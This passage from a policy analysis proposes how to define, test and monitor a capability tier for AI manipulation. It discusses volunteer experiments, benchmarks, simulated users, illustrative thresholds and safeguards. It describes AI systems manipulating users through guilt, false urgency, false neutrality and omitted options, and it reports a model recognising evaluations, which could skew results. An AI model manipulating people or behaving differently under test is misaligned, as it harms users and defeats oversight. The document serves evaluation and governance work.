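Other developers are also beginning to report on the risk. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses harmful manipulation alongside chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks. King announced that Google DeepMind was releasing all the materials needed to repeat its human studies, so that competitors could run the same experiment and compare results.

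### Beating expert persuaders

Researchers can also compare a model with professional or competitive persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* used elite debaters for this comparison. Human experts are a better baseline than cards for estimating how much AI would add to a political campaign, because a campaign without AI would use people.

A model that persuades people better than expert debaters is not necessarily manipulating them, since it may have better arguments. The experts are also not a baseline for honest persuasion, because debaters train to win on whichever side they are assigned, and some may exaggerate or leave out awkward evidence.

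Suppose a model moves people by 13 points when it may use any tactic and by 12 when it may use only honest arguments, while human experts move them by 7 and 4. With any tactic allowed, the model beats the experts by six points, but manipulation adds only one point to its effect and three to theirs. A study that tested only the unrestricted versions would show the six-point lead but not how much manipulation contributed to either effect.

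Measuring donations instead of opinions captures a more concrete effect but still doesn't distinguish manipulation from honest persuasion. A fundraiser who accurately describes a famine might raise as much as one who invents a deadline. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to check what they told donors and, ideally, ask the donors a week later whether they would give again knowing all the facts.

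### Cheaper tests without people

Experiments with thousands of volunteers are too slow and expensive to repeat for every version of a model, so developers also use automated tests. Akbulut and colleagues describe several. DarkBench, from 2025, checks single replies for manipulative design patterns such as flattery and attempts to keep the user talking. PersuSafety tests whether a model refuses unethical persuasion tasks over a longer conversation, and OpenDeception simulates conversations to look for deception.

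Another benchmark, APE, measures how often models attempt to persuade people on conspiratorial and harmful topics. According to *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, four leading models tested in August 2025 nearly always tried to persuade people on controversial and conspiratorial topics, but less often on clearly harmful ones. Later GPT and Claude models improved, while Gemini got worse.

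These tests are good at finding unwanted behaviour and comparing versions of a model. But a model that refuses to argue for extremism may argue for it very well once someone has removed its safeguards, and a capability tier has to cover that possibility. Akbulut and colleagues' main objection is that automated tests involve no person whose mind could change. Their policy task is a rough check on whether cue counts can replace experiments on people, and the results are discouraging, since a threefold difference in cues had little effect on outcomes. But the task compared one model under two sets of instructions, so cue counts might still help to distinguish between models.

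Simulated users allow longer conversations at low cost. Akbulut and colleagues had a language model play participants who knew either a little or a lot about the policy and either accepted suggestions easily or resisted them. The table shows the share of Gemini's replies that contained a manipulative cue in conversations with simulated participants and in those with real ones.

| Instructions to Gemini | Simulated participants | Real participants |
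|---|---|---|
| Explicit steering | 64.5% | 30.3% |
| Non-explicit steering | 22.3% | 8.8% |
| Help the user decide | 1.9% | Not part of the experiment |

The simulation ranked the two kinds of steering correctly but produced rates more than twice as high as those with real users, probably because simulated participants behave differently in conversation. With a threshold of 50% for explicit steering, Gemini would have been above it with simulated users and below it with real ones. Simulated users are therefore better suited to comparing models than to deciding whether a model exceeds a fixed threshold.

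One advantage of simulated users over volunteers is that researchers can give the model more aggressive instructions, since nobody can get hurt. Before using simulated users to test efficacy, a developer would have to show that the models that change simulated users' minds most also have the largest effect on people. Until then, a rise in cues is a good reason to run a new experiment on volunteers, but a low count doesn't justify skipping one.

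### What experiments on volunteers miss

Researchers can't ethically cause serious harm to test whether a model could cause it. Participants in these experiments could lose at most a bonus of a few pounds or dollars, and results at such small stakes may overstate or understate a model's effect when more is at risk. People probably guard their life savings more carefully than £1, but someone frightened about a real illness may be easier to pressure than a volunteer choosing between imaginary supplements. An evaluator could test part of this by varying the bonus. If a model's effect fell by half when the stake rose from £1 to £20, it would be risky to assume that the effect measured at £1 would hold for a decision about a pension.

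Paid volunteers also differ from ordinary users. They have to finish the conversation to complete the study, while ordinary users can stop at any time. But the volunteers are new to the chatbot, and someone who has relied on an assistant for a year may trust it much more. King presents the method as a way to measure manipulation "in the real world", but cautions that behaviour in the laboratory doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

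Each participant had one conversation, and the researchers measured its effects immediately, so they could not tell whether those effects faded over time or grew with repeated conversations. A model that spent three weeks gaining a widower's trust before mentioning an investment would seem harmless in a one-conversation test.

Akbulut and colleagues tested only text conversations between a model and the person it was trying to influence. They did not test models that write propaganda for others to spread, although influence operations are a central concern of OpenAI's framework. They left companionship, romance, mental health and the exploitation of vulnerable people to future research. King reports that Google DeepMind plans to study audio, video and images, and is exploring how to ethically test AI's influence on deeply held personal beliefs.

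The model may also behave differently in a test than in real use. thezvi reports that Gemini 4 Argon recognises evaluations much more often than earlier models, with unclear effects on the results. A model that recognised that the investment funds were fictional might hold back, or it might manipulate more freely because nobody could lose real savings. Even a model that does not recognise the test may manipulate less effectively than it could, because the researchers only gave it instructions, while a determined propagandist could train it on thousands of successful conversations.

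All these experiments also took place outside the EU, although the EU's Code is a large part of why developers need a manipulation tier. If people in India can respond so differently from people in Britain, a developer can't assume that British results hold for people in Poland or Portugal. The European Commission could reasonably ask for at least one experiment, with its own control group, in a country where the Code applies.

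## Writing a specific tier and testing it on hard cases

Two teams can reliably place the same model in the same tier only if the definition answers ten questions: who uses the model, with what access, on whom, by what means, with what effect, against what baseline, with what harm, at what scale, over what period, and shown by what test. The answers fit into one sentence:

> A model reaches the tier if *a test* shows that *a user* with *some access* could use it on *some people* and, by *some means*, produce *an effect* beyond *a baseline* and cause *a harm* to *a number of people* within *a period*.

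The user and the access matter because a fraudster with no technical training can only give a model instructions, while a government can train it further. Assuming a government's resources might put nearly every capable model in the tier, while assuming only a fraudster's would underrate a model whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework matches the test to the release, so testers train a model further if the company plans to publish its weights.

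The definition also has to cover a model that learned to manipulate in training, and people who only read what a model wrote.

### Three ways to trigger the tier

A cue design uses only transcripts. An evaluator instructs the model to persuade people and counts the conversations that contain at least one manipulative cue, such as guilt, fear or false urgency. The model reaches the tier if, for example, at least 20% of the conversations contain one. Evaluators can repeat this test for every new version of a model because it takes few resources.

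An outcome design measures whether talking to the model leads to harm, regardless of the means. The evaluator compares people who talked to the model with people who didn't, and the model reaches the tier if harmful outcomes are at least five percentage points more common in the first group. Nobody has to decide what counts as manipulation, but the evaluator needs volunteers and a standard of harm.

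A combined design requires both manipulative conduct and harm. Manipulative conduct means false statements about things the model would otherwise get right, false neutrality or unjustified pressure. The evaluator measures harm by comparing the model with an honest version of itself. This design takes the most resources because it needs transcripts, volunteers and an extra group of volunteers for the honest version.

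### A draft in three levels

The draft below uses the combined design. Level 2 is the main threshold, and all four quantities in its definition (500 people, €100, 30 days and 95%) are illustrative:

> A model reaches Level 2 if a customer with no special skill, using the public service and written instructions, could use it on members of the public with the following result. Compared with an honest version, the model's manipulative conduct leads at least 500 more people per million contacted into a listed decision that costs them €100 or more, or into a false belief that bears on a political choice, within 30 days of first contact. The evaluator places the model at this level unless a randomised experiment rules it out with 95% confidence.

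The developer would publish the list of decisions in advance. It might include investing savings, stopping a medicine, giving money away, and signing or keeping a paid contract. The same threshold applies to a model that manipulates without being instructed to. A model can also reach Level 2 by two other routes, one for vulnerable groups and one for professionals who decide on behalf of others.

| Level | A model belongs here if | Illustrative numbers |
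|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customers can get it to manipulate people, but it harms few more people than an honest version would | Manipulative conduct in 5% of conversations; fewer than 500 more people harmed per million contacted |
| 2 | It meets the definition above, or its manipulation harms a vulnerable group clearly more than other people, or it misleads professional decision-makers | 500 per million; or 10 points more harm in the vulnerable group; or 20 points more professionals choosing the worse option |
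| 3 | It could harm a large share of the people who talk to it, or could plan and run a harmful campaign with nobody directing it | 5,000 per million; or a four-week campaign that reaches the Level 2 rate |

To apply the rate, the evaluator has to assume what share of the people contacted will talk to the model. If 1% respond to an outsider's advertisement, a million contacts produce 10,000 conversations. The Level 2 threshold of 500 people harmed is then 5% of these users, a difference that an experiment with a few thousand volunteers can detect. Level 3 requires harm to half of these users.

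Suppose an assistant is already in daily use, and 20% of its users discuss a listed decision with it within the month. Out of a million users, that is 200,000 people, and 500 people are only 0.25% of them. If about 30% of people would make the worse choice anyway, the evaluator would need more than 250,000 people in each group to reduce the margin of error to 0.25 percentage points. A developer can't recruit that many volunteers before a release, but it could follow that many consenting users afterwards. The pre-release test is therefore much better at assessing misuse by outsiders than a slight fault in a popular assistant.

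Evidence could replace most of the illustrative numbers.

| Illustrative number | Evidence that would help to fix it |
|---|---|
| 1% and 20% of people engaging | Advertising trials in several countries; the developer's usage records |
| 500 and 5,000 people per million | Surveys of how many people existing fraud and misleading advertising harm |
| €100 | Household surveys on the size of loss that forces people to borrow or cut back |
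| 30 days and four weeks | Experiments that repeat conversations until the effect stops growing |
| 5% of conversations | Tests of how consistently several raters label the same passages |
| 10 points for vulnerable groups | Studies that recruit lonely, bereaved or indebted people |
| 20 points for professionals | Trials with several hundred professionals, and records of their unaided mistakes |

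The choice of a 95% confidence level depends on whether the developer would rather wrongly restrict a safe model or wrongly release a dangerous one, and no experiment can settle that.

### Seven verdicts on six uses

The six uses below are hard cases for different reasons. The election chatbot appears twice because the verdict depends on how it introduces itself. Since a tier classifies models rather than uses, the question in each case is whether a test that reproduced the use should count towards Level 2.

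A health ministry's vaccine service answers parents' worries truthfully. An election chatbot uses true but one-sided facts. In one version it is labelled as a party's own, and in the other it poses as a neutral guide. A charity's chatbot raises money with accurate accounts of a famine. A fraudster's chatbot sells shares in a company that doesn't exist. A companion app makes people feel guilty when they try to cancel their subscription. An AI adviser on a minister's computer leaves the best option out of its summaries.

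The results in the table are invented. "Harmed" means holding a relevant false belief in the vaccine and election cases, giving €100 or more to the charity, buying the fake shares, or keeping a subscription the person had meant to cancel. For the adviser, the table gives the share of experienced officials who chose the worse option in a realistic exercise.

| Use | Conversations with a cue | Harmed, no conversation | Harmed, honest version | Harmed, model as used |
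|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine service | 45% | 30% | 12% | 12% |
| Election chatbot, labelled | 4% | 30% | 37% | 37% |
| Election chatbot, posing as neutral | 4% | 30% | 37% | 45% |
| Charity fundraiser | 60% | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| Investment scam | 70% | 2% | 3% | 14% |
| Companion app | 40% | 20% | 20% | 23% |
| Minister's adviser | 2% | 20% | 20% | 45% |

The next table applies the three designs to these results.

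| Use | Should it count? | Cue design | Outcome design | Combined design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine service | No | Yes | No | No |
| Election chatbot, labelled | No | No | Yes | No |
| Election chatbot, posing as neutral | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Charity fundraiser | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Investment scam | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Companion app | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Minister's adviser | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

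The cue design misclassifies the vaccine service because true statements can look like cues. A parent who reads that measles can kill, or that most families vaccinate, has learned something relevant, but a simple count of cues would record these statements as an appeal to fear and pressure to conform. Calling this a mistake assumes that the service is honest. If the service hid a known side effect while posing as a neutral source, the combined design could count it too.

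The outcome design gives the wrong result for the charity because it counts every large gift as a loss. Under the combined design, none of the gifts count as results of manipulation, because the honest version raises just as much money. This holds whether or not famine relief is a good use of the donors' money.

The honest baseline also distinguishes the two election chatbots. Both leave voters with more false beliefs than no conversation would, because people who hear only one side draw wrong conclusions. But voters who know that a party runs the chatbot can allow for its one-sidedness. Only the eight points added by posing as neutral count.

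The companion app's average effect is three points, which is too small for the general threshold. Suppose a tenth of its users are lonely, and 40% of them keep paying, compared with 21% of the others. The guilt then adds 20 points for lonely users and one point for everyone else. That 19-point difference puts the app in Level 2 through the route for vulnerable groups. An outcome design with the same route would also include it.

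These invented figures separate the designs neatly, so seven correct verdicts are weak evidence for the combined design. A better cue design, which looked for the three kinds of manipulative conduct instead of a list of cues, would also get all seven right. The two designs would give different verdicts on a shopping assistant that nags every customer and persuades none. Its developer should fix that behavior, but the assistant does not need the same safeguards as a model that empties bank accounts.

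### Where the draft still errs

The draft excludes harm from honest persuasion. A model that used accurate arguments to talk people into ruinous investments would fall outside Level 2, and so would an assistant that openly and truthfully favoured its owner's political party in conversations with half the electorate. The second case may seriously threaten democracy, but it concerns how much power one company should have over public debate, which competition law or media law may handle better than a manipulation tier.

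The 30-day limit is another weakness, because the test would miss a fraud that takes three months. A longer test would delay every release, so developers may have to study slow manipulation separately and apply the results to later models.

Developers can also influence the result through the honest version. If it is slightly manipulative, the difference shrinks and the model looks safer. If its safety training makes it stiff and dull, the difference grows for reasons unrelated to manipulation. Outside assessors should therefore read the honest version's transcripts and compare its effect with that of a well-written, accurate leaflet.

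The route for professional decision-makers will probably cause the most false alarms. Suppose 25% of 50 officials choose the worse option with the suspect adviser, and 20% of another 50 do with the honest one. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −11 to 21 points, so the evaluator can't rule out a 20-point difference and must place the model in Level 2. With the same percentages but 200 officials in each group, the interval would run from about −3 to 13 points and the model would stay out of Level 2.

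Whether false alarms or misses cost more depends on the safeguards. Suppose wrongly classifying a model as Level 2 costs its developer €5 million in extra monitoring and customer checks. Missing a Level 2 model might help a fraudster contact ten million people. If 500 people in every million lost €3,000 each, the total loss would be €15 million. Treating a model as Level 2 then makes sense if the chance that it belongs there exceeds 25% (5 ÷ (5 + 15)).

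At Level 3, a false alarm might cost €500 million, because the developer would have to withhold a useful model from most customers. With ten times as many victims, a miss would cost €150 million, and the same calculation gives about 77%. This suggests that a developer should apply Level 2 unless the evidence rules it out, but apply Level 3 only once the best estimate reaches the threshold. The Level 2 rule is stricter than the calculated 25%, which is reasonable because the calculation leaves out votes, health and broken relationships. Level 3 should also require less proof where the harm would be hard to reverse, as with a stolen election.

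### OpenAI's case for leaving persuasion out

All three designs assume that a test before release can show something useful about later harm. One objection is that harm depends on how the model is used. The same model can write an honest appeal for one customer and a scam for another, and a tester doesn't know who the customers or their targets will be.

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, CBRN threats and model autonomy. OpenAI dropped persuasion in April 2025, arguing mainly that it did not meet the severity threshold for Version 2, which covers only capabilities that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI also said that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as technical standards and state laws for showing where content came from.

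OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It didn't explain how persuasion fared on each criterion. The last criterion is probably the hardest for persuasion to meet, because most false beliefs take time to do damage and people can correct them. Novelty is less of an obstacle than it seems, since OpenAI counts an old harm as new if AI makes it possible at a larger scale or a lower cost.

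OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the change, named three replacements: limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, investigations of misuse, and the Model Spec, a document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. The Model Spec isn't evidence of how the models actually behave. When OpenAI revised it in October 2026 to include honesty and human agency among its core values, the company acknowledged that current models did not yet fully reflect the document, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

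Experts disagreed about the removal. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quotes an AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI who thought it reasonable to deal with malicious persuasion through the terms of service. He considered the risk hard to evaluate before release and less clearly defined than help with weapons or cyberattacks. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at Brookings and other institutes, replied that the decision ignored context, because persuasion may be especially dangerous to children, people who know little about AI, and people in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies might drop risks from their frameworks just as their models came closer to posing them.

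thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agreed that society has to respond to persuasion too, but denied that this relieved OpenAI of responsibility. He pointed to the company's old Critical level, which described content persuasive enough "to convince almost anyone" to act on certain beliefs. A model like that could do a great deal of damage before anyone reviewed its conversations. He also passed on a suggestion from OpenAI's own o3 model that persuasion should return at least as a research category. That would commit the company to developing threat scenarios and tests without yet setting a threshold. The rewrite of the framework that Constantin reported in August 2026 would be an opportunity to do this.

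By May 2026, OpenAI's argument had shifted from how severe manipulation is to how to address it. Its Frontier Governance Framework sets a much lower threshold for severe harm and includes manipulation, but the company prefers to monitor for it after release rather than test for it beforehand.

### Testing the model or monitoring its use

Harm does depend on use, as the objection says, but this is true of other risks too. A model that explains how to make a toxin harms nobody unless a user has the intent, the ingredients and somewhere to work, yet OpenAI has tiers for that risk. Caputo and colleagues accept that users and their surroundings determine how dangerous a capability is, and conclude that tiers should take this into account. They say government AI institutes should supply threat information that companies lack, and developers should classify a system repeatedly, from before its main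 training until after its release.

Testing before release gives an earlier warning than monitoring. If victims of a new investment scam take six weeks to notice they can't withdraw their money, monitoring that depends on complaints will miss six weeks of fraud. Caputo and colleagues expect real cyberattacks to serve as "practical evaluations", because small attacks will probably come before large ones and existing reporting systems will record many of them. Manipulation has no comparable reporting system, and its victims often don't know they were manipulated.

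Monitoring also fails once a developer publishes a model's weights, because people can then run the model on their own computers, where the developer can't see their conversations. Google warns that releasing or altering the weights may allow people to remove the safeguards. The same applies if someone steals the weights. For such models, a test before release may be the developer's only chance to measure the danger.

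EU policy is another reason not to rely on monitoring alone. In April 2025, Goldman and Kahn reported that some members of the European Parliament objected to a draft of the Code of Practice that made testing for disinformation and harm to democracy voluntary. The final Code requires a tier for manipulation, and Microsoft's February 2026 framework lists harmful manipulation among its capability thresholds.

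Unlike tests, monitoring can reveal who is using a model and for what, and it can detect an effect of 0.25 points across a large user base. A developer should therefore let evidence from either monitoring or testing place a model in a higher tier.

Under such a combined trigger, the pre-release test sets a provisional level and incidents after release can raise it. For example, a model could move to Level 2 if its developer confirms three incidents within twelve months that each harmed at least 100 people, or one that harmed 1,000. These numbers are illustrative too. To confirm an incident, the developer would need transcripts showing manipulative conduct and evidence that the people affected made a harmful decision or formed a false belief. Conversations with a shared cause would count as one incident.

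Suppose a model's manipulative version harms two percentage points more volunteers than its honest version, with a confidence interval from 0 to 4 points. The model stays at Level 1 because the evaluator can rule out a five-point difference. Four months later, a bank reports that a fraudster used the model to take money from 1,300 customers, and the developer finds the conversations. The model moves to Level 2 even though its test result hasn't changed. The fraudster may have found better instructions than the testers did, or more people may have responded than the developer assumed.

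OpenAI's incident plan already draws on automated monitoring, user complaints, employees, regulators and the press, all of which could feed such a count. But a developer could keep its count low by not looking for incidents. An outside auditor could guard against this by running automated screening on a random sample of conversations, so that nobody has to read most of them. If the auditor screens 30,000 conversations and finds no manipulation, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 10,000, provided the screening misses nothing.

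A lack of incidents shouldn't lower a model's level without a new test. Google's framework allows weaker safeguards where past data suggest that people rarely attempt a given kind of misuse. That makes sense for attacks that leave visible damage, but a low count of manipulation incidents may only mean that few victims noticed. Developers can't reliably count incidents for models with published weights, so the pre-release threshold for those models should be lower, perhaps 250 people per million instead of 500.

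### What each level should require

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes three ways to protect against malicious users: the model refuses harmful requests, monitoring stops users before they do too much damage, or only trusted people get access. Refusals work less well for manipulation than for weapons, because a request for a moving letter to elderly donors looks the same whether a charity or a fraudster sends it. To tell them apart, the developer has to look at what the customer does over many conversations or find out who the customer is.

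| Level | Safeguards on the model | Safeguards on the service |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No training or instructions to influence opinions secretly; published rules for the model's behaviour | A usage policy against manipulation; checks on a sample of conversations |
| 2 | Training to refuse manipulative instructions; rewards for outsiders who find ways round the refusals | Monitoring of accounts; identity checks for customers who contact the public in large numbers; warnings to social media platforms |
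| 3 | Independent review of the safeguards before release; no publication of the weights | Long persuasive campaigns only for verified customers; no campaigns that run without human direction |

Several of these measures come from Google's framework and METR's template for the Code. METR allows for identity checks under any of the major risks if users' own prompts or training data could make a model much more capable. For cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons, it calls for such checks and suggests sending unverified customers' requests to a weaker model. The same arrangement could work for bulk persuasion at Level 2, without requiring identification from an ordinary user who wants help with a difficult email to a landlord.

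The developer also has to protect the weights from theft. For its manipulation level, Google recommends Security Level 2+, which may include background checks for staff with sensitive access, teams that look for insider threats, and simulated attacks by well-resourced opponents. It recommends the stricter Levels 3 and 4 for models that greatly accelerate or automate AI research. Google concludes that security measures that would substantially slow innovation aren't justified for manipulation, because it causes harm more slowly and society can defend itself.

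This argument is convincing for an influence campaign, because journalists, platforms and opponents have weeks to expose it. It is less convincing for a scam that empties an account in ten minutes or an AI adviser that misleads a minister on the morning of a decision. Someone who stole the model's weights would also escape all monitoring, so the more a developer relies on monitoring, the more it needs to protect the weights. Security Level 2+ seems adequate for Level 2 of the draft, but a Level 3 model probably needs stronger protection.

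### Keeping lawful advocacy out of the tier

A manipulation tier could easily become a way to restrict unwelcome opinions. The draft limits this risk by counting only the harm that manipulation causes beyond what honest argument would cause. A party, union, church or charity may use a Level 2 model to argue for one side, appeal to emotions that fit the facts and change as many minds as it can, but it may not present its chatbot as neutral or invent a deadline.

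OpenAI's reliance on usage rules restricts advocates more than this in one respect, because the company limits political campaigning and lobbying with its products even when the campaign is honest. Such a limit is easier to enforce than a rule about manipulation, and a private company may prefer to stay out of politics. But it deprives a small campaign group with accurate leaflets of a useful tool, and it doesn't affect a fraudster who never mentions politics.

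The safeguards can treat advocates unfairly even if the definition does not, because reviewers may see manipulation more readily in arguments they dislike. The developer could test for this by giving reviewers pairs of transcripts that use the same tactics for opposite causes and comparing how often they flag each side. Identity checks should establish who is responsible for an account, not which views it promotes. A campaign that loses access a week before an election needs its appeal decided within a day or two.
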